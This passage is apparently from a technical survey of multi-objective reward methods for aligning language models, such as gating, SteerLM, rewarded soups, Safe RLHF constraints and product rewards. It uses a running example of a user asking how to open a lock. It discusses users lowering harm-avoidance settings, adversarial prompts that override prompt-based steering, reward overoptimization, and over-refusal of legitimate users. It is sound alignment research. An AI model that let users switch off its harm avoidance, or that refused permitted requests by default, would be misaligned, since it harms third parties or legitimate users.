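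Unfamiliar prompts are probably the most serious risk. The gate's outputs always add up to 1, so it cannot abstain. If a dangerous request looks like an ordinary programming task, the gate may give safety almost no weight, and the reward then favors compliance where safety matters most. In the lock example, a gate that put 0.2 on harm avoidance instead of 0.5 would reinforce full instructions for the locked-out user. A developer could set a minimum weight of 0.4 on harm avoidance. This would keep the locksmith reply ahead of the instructions however badly the gate misjudged the request, but it would also deny the instructions to the trainee.

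### The case for gating

Fixed weights don't necessarily reflect what anyone intended either. A benchmark search also produces weights that nobody chose, and these apply even to requests for which nobody would choose them. A gate can reproduce any fixed weights by giving the same output for every prompt, so the best possible gate is at least as good as the best fixed set, and better if the right trade-off varies between prompts. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) proves a similar result for merged models, where mixing proportions that depend on the input can reach outcomes that fixed proportions can't. These results show what is possible, but training may not find the best gate.

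Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) give another argument for flexible weights in *MiCRo*. They prove that when annotators belong to groups with different preferences, a single reward model has an error that more capacity can't remove, and that this error grows as the groups disagree more. Their alternative trains several reward models at once on ordinary comparisons, without attribute ratings, and weights them according to the prompt. But the prompt alone isn't enough when people disagree about the same prompt. A single model can already predict how opinion divides on any one pair of responses, and both a single model and a mixture need information about a person to predict that person's choice.

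MiCRo therefore has a second stage that uses such information, for example a user's instruction. It multiplies each reward model's weight by $e^{-L/\tau}$, where $L$ is that model's loss on a new comparison and $\tau$ controls how fast the weights change, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If two models start with equal weights and give the chosen response probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their new weights at $\tau = 1$ are 0.75 and 0.25. The gate then learns to predict these updated weights, which requires only a small number of comparisons. Shen and colleagues report that the full method performs as well as methods that rely on attribute labels or test-time adaptation.

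In reinforcement learning, a gate like ArmoRM's also has an advantage over methods that set the weights after reading the response. It uses only the prompt, so the policy can't lower the weight on safety through what it writes in the response. The protection is incomplete in long conversations, where the prompt includes the policy's own earlier replies.

Developers who want context-dependent weights without a learned gate can define a few request types, such as emergencies, coding and personal advice, and choose weights for each by hand. They can debate each type's weights and test them on ranked responses. They still need a classifier to identify the type, and it will sometimes be wrong, as the automatic labels of Mu and colleagues were. But a wrong label is much easier to find and correct than a wrong set of 19 weights.

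## Training a model that takes the weights as an input

A gate sets the weights based only on the question. It can treat an emergency differently from a homework question, but it gives the same weights to two students who ask the same homework question, even though they may want answers of different lengths. In 2023 and 2024, researchers developed several ways to delay the choice of weights until someone uses the model. Some train a single model that takes the desired scores or weights in its prompt. Others train a specialist model for each principle and blend the specialists on demand.

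### SteerLM

*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early single-model method from NVIDIA. It uses supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses, instead of reinforcement learning.

The team first trains an attribute predictor, a language model that reads a prompt and a response and writes out ratings from 0 to 9 for seven attributes: quality, helpfulness, creativity, humor, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness. The human ratings used to train it come from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced collection of 48,800 conversations. The predictor then labels all the training data, including 348,600 conversations from Bai and colleagues that had no such ratings. It also relabels the Open Assistant responses, because some annotators are stricter than others and the predictor applies one standard.

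Next, the team fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model to produce each response $y$ from the prompt $x$ and the ratings $v$, by minimizing $-\log P(y \mid x, v)$. Bad responses are useful because the model learns to associate them with a label such as "quality 2", whereas ordinary fine-tuning would train it to imitate them.

In the last step, the model writes new responses to the training prompts, with quality set to 9 and the other ratings drawn from combinations that occur in the data. The predictor rates these responses, and the team fine-tunes the model again on the responses with their predicted ratings. For example, if the prompt asked for humor 9 but the predictor rates the response 4, the team trains on that response with a humor rating of 4.

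Anyone who uses the finished model can choose the ratings. For their main test, Dong and colleagues set quality and helpfulness to 9 and everything else to 0. With GPT-4 as the judge, their model with 43 billion parameters scored 104.2% of ChatGPT 3.5's total on 80 questions. The same base model scored 79.7% when they fine-tuned it on Open Assistant without any ratings, and adding the human ratings raised this to 96.2%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from separating good responses from bad ones, which doesn't require adjustable settings. (Twelve volunteers also ranked the model above ChatGPT 3.5, but the confidence intervals overlap widely.)

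The settings change the output, though unevenly. On 100 provocative prompts, the average score from a toxicity classifier rose from 0.063 to 0.104 as the toxicity setting went from 0 to 9. More than half of that rise came between settings 0 and 3. ChatGPT 3.5 scored 0.066. When asked for a joke, the model told one with the humor setting at 9, but at 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any.

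### Asking for a level or stating a weight

SteerLM's settings are levels rather than weights. Setting humor to 3 requests a response with that much humor, while a weight on humor sets how much of something else the model should give up to be funnier. The difference matters when no response has the requested levels. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, give the example of a user who wants a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with helpfulness 10 and verbosity 1. A summary that helpful and that short may not exist, in which case the model's behavior is hard to predict.

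The same thing happens if the locked-out user asks for helpfulness of 0.9 and harm avoidance of 0.8. The full instructions (A) meet the first level and the locksmith reply (B) meets the second, but no reply meets both, and the model can't tell from the two numbers which level to give up. With a weighted sum, some available response always scores highest. A user can also request levels that are too low. Levels of 0.5 and 0.6 match reply D, the list of tools with a lecture about burglary, which no positive weights would select.

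Levels are still the better choice for some purposes. For example, a game designer may want an innkeeper to be only mildly rude, but a positive weight on rudeness would always reward more rudeness.

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, combine the two. Their model is trained on levels, like SteerLM, but the user states weights and a formula converts them into levels. The obvious formula places each requested score in proportion to its weight, so a weight of 0.5 asks for the midpoint between the lowest and highest scores in the training data. If those ranges match the ones in the lock example, equal weights ask for helpfulness of 0.5 and harm avoidance of 0.65, which is almost exactly the lecture. Yang and colleagues found that this formula did worse than their own. With $N$ scores, theirs requests

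$$R_i = \begin{cases} r_i^{\max} & \text{if } w_i \ge 1/N \\ r_i^{\min} + N w_i\,(r_i^{\max} - r_i^{\min}) & \text{if } w_i < 1/N \end{cases}$$

At equal weights, the formula sets the target at the maximum for both principles, 0.9 for helpfulness and 1.0 for harm avoidance. No reply reaches that target, and the nearest is B. With a weight of 0.8 on harm avoidance, the target is 0.42 for helpfulness and 1.0 for harm avoidance. The nearest reply is still B, although a weighted sum would select the refusal (C). The numbers the user types therefore behave only roughly like weights, and the model has to extrapolate whenever the formula sets a target that no reply can reach.

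Extrapolation is hard because ordinary data contains few responses that score highly on several principles at once. Yang and colleagues therefore add a second stage, in which the model writes responses with every requested score but one set to the maximum. They discard those that fall below the 70th percentile on every score and fine-tune on the rest. On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the method reached better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness than separate reinforcement learning runs for each weighting. The reward models that labelled the training data were also used to score the results, which probably inflates the scores of a method that trains directly on those labels.

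Wang, Lin and colleagues, some of whom later built ArmoRM, put the weights in the prompt. In their method, directional preference alignment, the prompt gives a direction $(v_1, v_2)$ with $v_1^2 + v_2^2 = 1$, and each response is scored by $v_1 r_1 + v_2 r_2$, where $r_1$ is helpfulness and $r_2$ is verbosity. At (0.8, −0.6), an extra point of verbosity lowers the score unless helpfulness rises by at least 0.75 points. A summary with helpfulness 60 and verbosity 40 then scores 24, while a longer one with helpfulness 70 and verbosity 60 scores 20. At (1, 0), the longer summary scores higher because only helpfulness counts.

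The team samples five directions for each prompt and generates 16 responses for each direction. They keep the response that scores highest for that direction and fine-tune the model on it, with the direction included in the prompt. After four rounds, the model had a better trade-off between helpfulness and verbosity than SteerLM. It also beat a model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Both results are based on scores from the team's own reward model. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers, the new method still beat SteerLM but only roughly matched DPO.

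### Blending specialists

In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) train one model for each reward, all from the same starting point, and then average the models' parameters. (Papers on this method often call the parameters "weights" too.) For two models with parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the blend has parameters $\lambda\theta_1 + (1-\lambda)\theta_2$, where $\lambda$ is the mixing proportion. Changing $\lambda$ gives a model with a different trade-off without further training.

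Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks normally produces nonsense, but Rame and colleagues argue that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network stay close enough together for the average to work. Their condition is that a blend should score at least as well on every reward as the same mixture of the specialists' scores, and their experiments with LLaMA-7B supported it. They also compared the blends with models trained separately on different weighted sums, measuring the area by which each set of results fell short of an ideal point. The blends did slightly worse on news summaries (0.367 against 0.340, where lower is better) and slightly better on summaries of Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186).

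Yang and colleagues later found that separate training consistently beat the blends. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under the usual KL penalty, the best policy for a given weighting does not always lie on the line between the specialists' parameters.

Shi and colleagues combine the specialists' predictions during generation, without changing any parameters. For each possible next token, they raise each specialist's probability to the power of that specialist's weight, multiply the results, and choose the token with the highest product. For whole responses, training a specialist on reward $r_i$ ideally multiplies the starting probabilities by $e^{r_i/\beta}$ and rescales them. If the weights add up to 1, the combination multiplies the starting probabilities by $e^{(w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2)/\beta}$, as the best policy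 for the weighted sum of rewards does.

In the lock example, with $\beta = 0.1$ and equal starting probabilities, a helpfulness specialist gives the full instructions 95% of the time and the locksmith reply 5%. A harm-avoidance specialist refuses 88% of the time and gives the locksmith reply 12%. Combining them at equal weights gives the locksmith reply 63% of the time, exactly as often as a policy trained on the sum would. A plain average of the specialists' probabilities would give that reply only 8% of the time, because it would mostly produce either instructions or refusals.

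Working one token at a time only approximates this. The method still achieved 12.8% more reward than parameter averaging when Shi and colleagues weighted helpfulness, harmlessness and humor equally. It did worse than separate training at balancing harmlessness against humor. It can combine models of different sizes if they share a vocabulary, but every specialist model has to be in memory and run on every token.

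Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, instead make separate training cheaper. Their method extends DPO to several objectives. It trains on comparisons for one principle and corrects them with a reward model for the other, using the loss

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{w_1}\left[\beta\,\Delta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - w_2\,\Delta r_2\right]\right)$$

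where $\Delta$ is the value for the preferred response minus the value for the other one. Suppose people's choices imply that one response is 1 point more helpful, but a harm model scores it 2 points lower. At equal weights the two differences combine to $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, so training shifts the policy toward the less helpful response. With 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harm avoidance, they combine to $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$, and training shifts it the other way. Zhou and colleagues report results at least as good as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum, with a third of the computation. But each weighting still needs its own model, so the user can only choose among those the developer has already trained.

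| Method | What the developer trains | What someone sets at use |
|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | One model | A level for each attribute |
| Rewards-in-Context | One model | Weights, which a formula turns into levels |
| Directional preference alignment | One model | The ratio between weights |
| Rewarded soups | One model per principle | Proportions for averaging parameters |
| Decoding-time combination | One model per principle | Weights on the models' predictions |
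| Multi-objective DPO | One model per weighting | A choice among finished models |

The methods differ greatly in how much compute they need. For two rewards and five weightings, Yang and colleagues used 1,477 GPU hours for separate reinforcement learning runs and 623 for rewarded soups. Their own method took 54 hours without its second stage and 153 with two rounds of it. The advantage of a single model grows with the number of principles, since each added principle means many more runs when training separately on a grid of weightings.

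### Whether the model follows the setting

Several papers from 2026 keep the single-model design. *One Model for All* (2026) covers a range of user preferences in one training run. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) states the weights in plain English, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and chooses the training weightings adversarially, which should focus training on the settings the model handles worst. *MATO* (2026) lets users describe the objectives themselves in words, such as "explain concepts for a beginner", and makes the adjustment when the model is used. Its objection to older methods is that separate training needs a model for every combination, while methods that guide decoding with reward models need a new reward model for each new objective.

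A more basic problem is that researchers have often measured the wrong thing. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can score well on the standard measures while hardly responding to the stated preference. A common measure is the area of score combinations that the model's outcomes match or beat, counted from zero. In the lock example, replies A, B and C together cover an area of 0.59, and B alone covers 0.48, so a model that ignored its setting and always gave B would get 81% of the full mark. A model that gave instructions when the user asked for caution, and refusals when the user asked for help, would get 100%. Results that compare only the sets of outcomes, as much of the work on rewarded soups does, can't rule out such failures. SteerLM's toxicity test is more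 convincing because it measured the effect of changing one setting.

In NVIDIA's own HelpSteer2 project, Wang and colleagues note a related weakness. The original SteerLM training teaches the model which responses go with which labels, but has no term that penalizes it for missing the requested ratings. Their revised version, SteerLM 2.0, samples several responses from the original model, uses the reward model's ratings to estimate how likely each response should be given the requested attributes, and trains the policy toward those probabilities.

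SteerLM's fine-tuning also lacks a KL penalty. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its version of SteerLM drifted far from the starting model on dialogue and reached a very high perplexity, meaning its text was very improbable by the measure used. That version collected responses differently from the original, so the model Dong and colleagues released may not have the same drift.

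Even a model trained to follow every setting has trouble when two attributes rise together in its data. Longer answers tend to get higher helpfulness scores, so a policy that maximizes helpfulness becomes wordier even with no weight on verbosity. Wang, Lin and colleagues therefore trained only on (helpfulness, verbosity) weights from (1, 0) to about (0.71, −0.71), which never reward length. A user who wants a very long answer has no setting for it, and the model's behavior at (0.6, 0.8) is unknown. Data are also sparse for very detailed answers in very few words, because such answers hardly exist. Collecting more data can't help much there, although it could help with combinations that are merely rare, such as a funny answer to a tax question.

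Progress on this trade-off is hard to judge. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) blends separately learned directions for helpfulness and verbosity, but it scores the resulting text with the reward model released for directional preference alignment in 2024. Text that gets a higher score from that model may not be better by other standards, as the comparison with GPT-4 Turbo showed.

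### Who may change which setting

Rame and colleagues give the strongest reason for leaving the choice of weights open until after training. When developers fix the trade-off beforehand, a few engineers decide it for everyone, and users can't see what they decided. Kim and colleagues raise the problem of specifying weights in advance. An adjustable model eases this problem because a user can try a setting, read the answer and try another.

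This argument works well for brevity, humor or technical detail, where the user gets both the benefits and the drawbacks, but badly for harm avoidance. If the person asking about the lock is a burglar, the harm falls on whoever lives in the flat, who has no say in the setting. The users who gain most from lowering the harmlessness weight are the ones the developer added it to restrain. Yet researchers often include harmlessness among the adjustable scores, as *Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) does alongside helpfulness and honesty. This leaves the user to settle the conflict between principles, possibly in their own favor. Shi and colleagues' method even accepts negative weights, so unrestricted access would let a user reward the model for doing what the harm scorer penalizes.

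Yang and colleagues acknowledge that malicious users could request harmful scores. They say every method of this kind has this problem, and recommend extra checks and filters. Dong and colleagues suggest giving users only some of the settings unless they can show an acceptable use, such as writing dialogue for a game. A developer could apply this in layers. Users would control length and tone, a company that trains locksmiths could lower the weight on harm avoidance for its students, and only the developer could change that weight for everyone.

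However, removing the setting for an unwanted behavior doesn't by itself prevent that behavior. Dong and colleagues left out attributes such as hate speech and personal information because they never want them in a response. But they kept all the Open Assistant conversations, so the model could learn from hateful responses that aren't labeled as hateful. The toxicity rating probably flags most of these. A safer design would include the hate-speech rating in training, then fix it at 0 and hide it from users.

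The setting also needs protection from the rest of the prompt, because if it is ordinary text, a user may be able to contradict it further down. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute this to how language models are trained. A model without a separate control signal has to infer from the text what kind of writing should come next, so whoever writes the text can influence the result. Their 3-billion-parameter model reads 844 features, each set as wanted, unwanted or open, through a separate encoder that the conversation can't alter. They trained the model this way from the start of pretraining and report that its steering withstood adversarial prompts that defeated prompt-based steering in comparable models. These settings aren't weights, though, so the method doesn't protect a chosen trade-off between principles.

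Suppose the developer does let the locked-out user choose the weight $w$ on harm avoidance, and the model follows it perfectly. With $\beta = 0.1$ and equal starting probabilities, it would answer as follows:

| Weight on harm avoidance | A, full instructions | B, locksmith, legal routes, partial help | C, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 20% | 0.5% |
| 0.4 | 42% | 52% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 63% | 14% |
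| 0.8 | 1% | 35% | 64% |

At a weight of 0.2, the model gives the user the instructions four times out of five, and the user can ask again if it first suggests calling a locksmith. Even with the minimum of 0.4 suggested for a gate, the model gives full instructions 42% of the time. Reducing the KL penalty to $\beta = 0.02$ only lowers this to 27%. Raising the minimum to 0.8 nearly eliminates the instructions but makes the model refuse almost two thirds of the time, including when the user really is locked out. To make the instructions rare at every setting without so many refusals, a developer has to restrict the responses directly, for example with a safety constraint at decoding time.

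## Using constraints, thresholds and products instead of a sum

In a weighted sum, a high enough score on one principle can make up for a loss on another. Developers sometimes want to prevent this, for example by requiring every reply to be reasonably safe, however useful a less safe one would be. A weight can't express that requirement directly, so researchers have tried limiting average harm, switching between scores, multiplying them, ranking principles in strict order, and training only on examples that involve no trade-off.

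### Responses that no weight selects

If the model never comes up with the locksmith reply (B), the locked-out user gets the full instructions (A), the refusal (C), or the list of tools with a lecture about burglary (D).

| Response | Helpfulness | Harm avoidance | Sum at w = 0.5 | Sum at w = 0.533 | Sum at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, full instructions | 0.9 | 0.3 | **0.60** | **0.58** | 0.54 |
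| C, refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | **0.58** | **0.64** |
| D, tools and a lecture | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

Neither A nor C beats D on both scores, and D is the only reply that reaches 0.5 on both. But the weighted sum is highest for A when $w$ is below 0.533 and for C when it is above, so no weight selects D. On a plot of the two scores, D lies below the straight line from A to C. Researchers call a front with such a dent non-convex, and often say weighted sums fail on such fronts.

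That is true of single responses but mostly false of policies, because a policy can randomize. A policy that gives A 55% of the time and C 45% of the time averages 0.54 on helpfulness and 0.615 on harm avoidance, which is better than D on both. D is therefore not on the Pareto front of randomized policies, and nothing is lost if the sum never selects it. More generally, randomizing makes the set of achievable average scores convex, so every point on its Pareto front is optimal for some choice of weights.

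The claim does matter when each reply has to be balanced, because a user receives one particular reply rather than the average. A burglar who is refused can also ask again, and the mixed policy has a 91% chance of giving out the full instructions at least once in three attempts.

It also matters when the policy can't represent the mixture. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, point out that the optimization problem is concave over all randomized policies but not over the parameters of a neural network. A model that always picks the likeliest next token can't randomize on a given prompt at all. (It can still give instructions for one wording of the question and refuse another, which produces a similar average across users.)

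Even when the mixture is available, no weight in a plain weighted sum makes it the unique best choice. At $w = 0.533$, A, C and every mixture of the two tie, and at any other weight either A or C alone is best. To get a particular mixture, the developer needs either a KL penalty or a direct limit on one of the scores.

### Setting a limit and letting training find the weight

*Safe RLHF*, from a team at Peking University, replaces the weight with a limit. Annotators label each response as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, then rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. Training pushes the cost model's score above zero for unsafe responses and below zero for safe ones, so zero marks a boundary between the two that a model trained only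 on comparisons lacks.

The team's ideal was a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt. They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limit the average instead:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

where $R$ is the reward, $C$ is the cost and $d$ is a margin that the developer chooses. Training then alternates between two updates. One trains the policy on $R - \lambda C$. The other adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$, which rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls, though never below zero, once it is under. The multiplier works exactly like a weight, but training sets it and the developer sets only the limit.

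In the lock example, suppose the developer wants the highest helpfulness that keeps average harm avoidance at 0.7 or more, and B is available again. Ignoring the KL penalty, the best policy gives B 80% of the time and A 20% of the time, which averages exactly 0.7 on harm avoidance and 0.66 on helpfulness. The right multiplier is 0.6, the exchange rate at which A and B tie. Always giving B would be safer than the limit requires but reduce average helpfulness by 0.06.

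The team compared the adjustable multiplier with fixed weights on the cost of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one principle at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but they still improved the model less than the adjustable multiplier did, according to GPT-4's judgements.

This result is surprising because, at least under a KL penalty, a fixed weight equal to the right multiplier should lead to the same best policy. Part of the gap could come from the coarse grid, since the team tried no values between 1 and 2. A moving weight may also make training easier. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) note that fixing the weights at their ideal values from the start doesn't guarantee that training reaches the solution. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

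After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the team's test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%, according to human labels, and human evaluators found the model much more helpful. Each round added new comparisons, and from the second round the team attacked the model to find prompts it handled badly. The improvement therefore came from the whole procedure, not just the constraint.

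A constraint of this kind protects a stated level of average safety, and the developer doesn't have to guess an exchange rate between safety and other goals. But the developer has to trust the boundary between safe and unsafe. In this project, crowdworkers drew that boundary, and they agreed with each other about safety 66.5% of the time.

### Target levels for each reward

Moskovitz and colleagues use limits to stop training from raising a score too far. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using one reward for how closely the model's wording matched a human reply and another for whether it had the same intent, such as informing or asking. As either reward rose, the quality of the replies first improved and then declined. They estimated quality by averaging other automatic metrics instead of using human judgement.

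The researchers call the turning point a proxy point. In their most successful version, the policy stays as close as possible to the starting model while bringing each reward exactly to its proxy point. The multipliers in this version can be negative, so a reward that overshoots its proxy point becomes a penalty, whereas a fixed positive weight would keep pushing the score upward.

The version with exact targets, and another that only requires each reward to reach its target, did better than ordinary PPO with fixed weights. Each side had ten preliminary runs to find its weights or targets, so the comparison was fair in that respect. The version with exact targets also held up better when training lasted three times as long. But maximizing the weighted sum with the targets as ceilings gave worse results, probably because training became less stable.

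The targets have to be fairly accurate. When Moskovitz and colleagues lowered them by 10%, quality rose faster at first but leveled off sooner. Raising them by 10% made the policy overshoot the useful range of the rewards. The researchers also had to find the two targets together, since the best level for one reward depended on the other.

This requires a trusted measure of quality, which developers usually lack. With human evaluators, every check during training would take time and money. The team reduced the expense with a search that adjusts the targets within a single run, though one of its searches stopped at a combination that was only locally best. The team also studied just two rewards on a small model, and it is unclear how well anyone could locate ten proxy points at once.

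### Why the multiplier and the policy oscillate

The policy and the multiplier respond to each other, so both can oscillate. Suppose that in the lock example the policy adapts fully after each update, and the multiplier then changes by half the gap between the limit and the current average. At $\lambda = 0.58$, the policy always gives the full instructions. It falls 0.4 short of the limit, so the multiplier rises to 0.78. The policy now always gives the locksmith reply and exceeds the limit by 0.1, so the multiplier drops by 0.05 at each of the next four updates, returning to 0.58.

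In every cycle, the policy gives A once and B four times, which is the right mixture on average over training. But the developer releases one model, usually the last, and it gives every user the same reply.

Li and colleagues show that standard methods guarantee convergence only for this kind of average. In the simplest version of the problem, the policy and the multiplier spiral away from the solution, and with a step size of 0.1, each update can leave them 0.5% further from it. The researchers propose an optimistic method, which predicts the next gradient for both, takes a provisional step, and then corrects it. They prove that the last policy converges to the solution if the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. For a neural network, they prove only that it gets close, with an error that depends on how well the network can approximate the ideal policy.

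Papers also report practical problems with the multipliers. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) describes the joint training in *Safe RLHF* as more complex and unstable than ordinary RLHF. Moskovitz and colleagues had to limit the momentum of the multiplier updates, because otherwise a multiplier could stay high long after the policy met its target. They also used a smooth function to keep the multipliers between −1 and 1. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which reimplements the method, reports that this function caused the same delay and replaces it with a simple cutoff.

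In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) fix the multiplier instead of adjusting it, and apply it only to the amount by which average cost exceeds the limit. In the lock example, any multiplier above 0.6 then makes the 80/20 mixture optimal, so the developer doesn't need to find an exact value. The paper also shows that if rewards run from 0 to $R_{\max}$, a multiplier of at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$ keeps the average excess below $\varepsilon$. For rewards up to 1 and an excess of 0.05, that means a multiplier of 20, far more than the example needs. In practice, the team uses a moderate multiplier without calculating the bound.

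### What an average limit allows

Pandit and colleagues criticize multiplier methods for meeting their limits only on average over successive versions of the policy during training. Their fixed penalty removes the need for that average, but they acknowledge that their own limit applies to the average response. The policy in the lock example therefore still gives one user in five the full instructions.

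The average also covers all the prompts. If nine out of ten requests are harmless, such as those for a soup recipe, and their replies score 1.0 on harm avoidance, the policy can give full instructions to everyone who asks about locks and still average 0.93. The strictness of a limit therefore depends as much on the mix of prompts as on the limit's value. The Safe RLHF team adjusted that mix at the start of each round, which could change how strict the limit was even if its value stayed the same.

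*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) lists two methods from the same group that set stricter limits. HC-RLHF replaces the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, so that many very safe responses can't make up for a few terrible ones.

Stricter limits also depend more on the scorer's accuracy. Pandit and colleagues used the cost model from Safe RLHF to score a harmless reply to a question about a character in a novel who needs to pick a lock. The reply recommended calling a locksmith, but the model gave it 0.80, and scores above zero count as unsafe. They suspect that the model reacts to words such as "lock picking" regardless of how a reply uses them.

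They also blame the training data. Five responses to one prompt yield five safety labels but ten comparisons, and each comparison raises the cost of the less safe response even if both are harmless. Their own cost model learns from safety labels alone. The Safe RLHF team had also tested a plain safety classifier, which improved harmlessness much less than their combined model did. The two projects used different data and penalties, so neither result shows which scorer is better.

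### A constraint at decoding time

Chittepu and colleagues apply the constraint at inference time, without changing the trained model. The model writes several responses, and the system returns the one with the highest $R - \lambda C$. A developer can change the limit without retraining the model.

To set the multiplier $\lambda$, the researchers sample responses to a small set of prompts and calculate what the best policy under a KL penalty would do at different values of $\lambda$. Average cost never rises as $\lambda$ grows, so a binary search can find the right value. In the lock example, with $\beta = 0.1$, equal starting probabilities and a minimum of 0.7 for average harm avoidance, a multiplier of 0.6 gives an average of 0.55, which is too low, and 1.2 gives 0.79, which is higher than necessary. The midpoint, 0.9, gives 0.72, and the search ends at about 0.86. At that value, the policy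 gives the full instructions 21% of the time, the locksmith reply 76% and the refusal 3%.

This constraint doesn't solve the problem of the user who keeps asking. It penalizes harm using a multiplier, and its guarantee about average harm comes from the same theory as in Safe RLHF. That guarantee applies only to whole responses. It no longer held when the researchers used the same multiplier to steer the choice of each token, and every such method they tried scored lower for helpfulness than the unsteered model on the reward model used for evaluation.

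On models with 3 billion parameters, choosing among whole responses gave the best trade-off of the decoding methods, but Safe RLHF did better. When GPT-4o-mini judged the responses instead of dedicated reward and cost models, changing the multiplier made almost no difference. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini merges helpfulness and harmlessness into a general impression, and its ratings of the two did have a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the dedicated models. But the dedicated models come from the group behind Safe RLHF, which also supplied the data for the scorers that chose the responses, so the multiplier's effect may be clearest in ratings from models trained on similar data.

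A developer who wants a limit on every reply can discard the responses that score below 0.7 on harm avoidance and return the most helpful of the rest. In the lock example, this always returns the locksmith reply if the model has produced one. The system also needs a fallback, such as a refusal, for when nothing passes. Because the limit applies to each reply, good replies can't offset a bad one as they could in an average, but a single scoring error can decide the outcome. If the scorer mistook the locksmith reply for a dangerous one, the user would get a refusal.

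### Switches and strict priorities

A switch uses one score under some conditions and another otherwise. Touvron and colleagues (2023) describe one in *Llama 2*, the report on Meta's open models. They trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, each with scores from 0 to 1. The reward was the safety score if they had tagged the prompt as likely to draw out unsafe responses, or if the response's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it was the helpfulness score. They rescaled the result before using it to train the language model.

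Meta chose the threshold of 0.15 using a safety test set. About 89% of the responses below it were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe responses scored above it. The tags on risky prompts had to make up for those misses.

The rule protects against a very helpful answer outweighing a clear danger, but it ignores one of the principles completely in each case. If someone has tagged the lock question, only safety counts and the refusal gets the highest reward. If nobody has, even the full instructions, with a safety score of 0.3, pass the threshold, so only helpfulness counts and the instructions get the highest reward. The locksmith reply loses both times. It would win on the untagged question if the threshold were between 0.3 and 0.8, because the rewards would then be 0.3 for the full instructions, 0.6 for the locksmith reply and 0.1 for the refusal.

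In that example, the switch oddly gives the unsafe instructions a higher reward than the refusal, because it scores the instructions on safety and the refusal on helpfulness. A response can also lose reward by becoming slightly safer. If its helpfulness is 0.05, raising its safety from 0.14 to 0.16 lowers its reward from 0.14 to 0.05.

A strict priority order compares responses on one principle first and uses the next only to break ties. With harm avoidance first, the refusal wins in the lock example because it scores 1.0 on harm avoidance and the other response scores 0.8. No gain on a lower principle can make up for a loss on the top one. But detailed scores almost never tie, so the lower principles have almost no influence in practice, and an error of 0.001 in the harm score can outweigh a large difference in helpfulness.

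A strict order is also hard to turn into a reward. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no single numerical score can represent such an order over two continuous scales. If harm-avoidance scores come in steps of 0.1 and helpfulness runs from 0 to 1, a weighted sum can reproduce the order, but only if harm avoidance has more than ten times the weight of helpfulness. The alternative is to treat all responses above some harm-avoidance score, say 0.7, as equally safe and then compare their helpfulness. The locksmith reply then wins, but the developer must again choose a threshold.

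### Multiplying the scores

OpenAI used a product to train GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give the reward for a response to a safety-related prompt as

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both from 0 to 1. A severe or definite violation of OpenAI's content policy gets a safety score of 0, a borderline one something in between, and a fully compliant response 1. Helpfulness can be direct, by doing what the user asked, or indirect, by explaining a refusal and offering safer alternatives.

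A product never exceeds the lower of the two scores, so a response can't earn a high reward by doing well on only one principle. It can also select responses that a sum can't:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harm avoidance | Product | Product with the compressed harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, full instructions | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | **0.77** |
| B, locksmith, legal routes, partial help | 0.6 | 0.8 | **0.48** | 0.58 |
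| C, refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| D, tools and a lecture | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

The locksmith reply has the highest product, and if the model can't produce it, D comes first. Randomizing between A and C doesn't help, because the average of their products is always below 0.30. The trade-off changes with the scores: a point of harm avoidance is worth 3 points of helpfulness at A and only 0.1 at C. (Adding the logarithms of two scores ranks responses in the same way, which is the idea behind the log-sigmoid transformation.)

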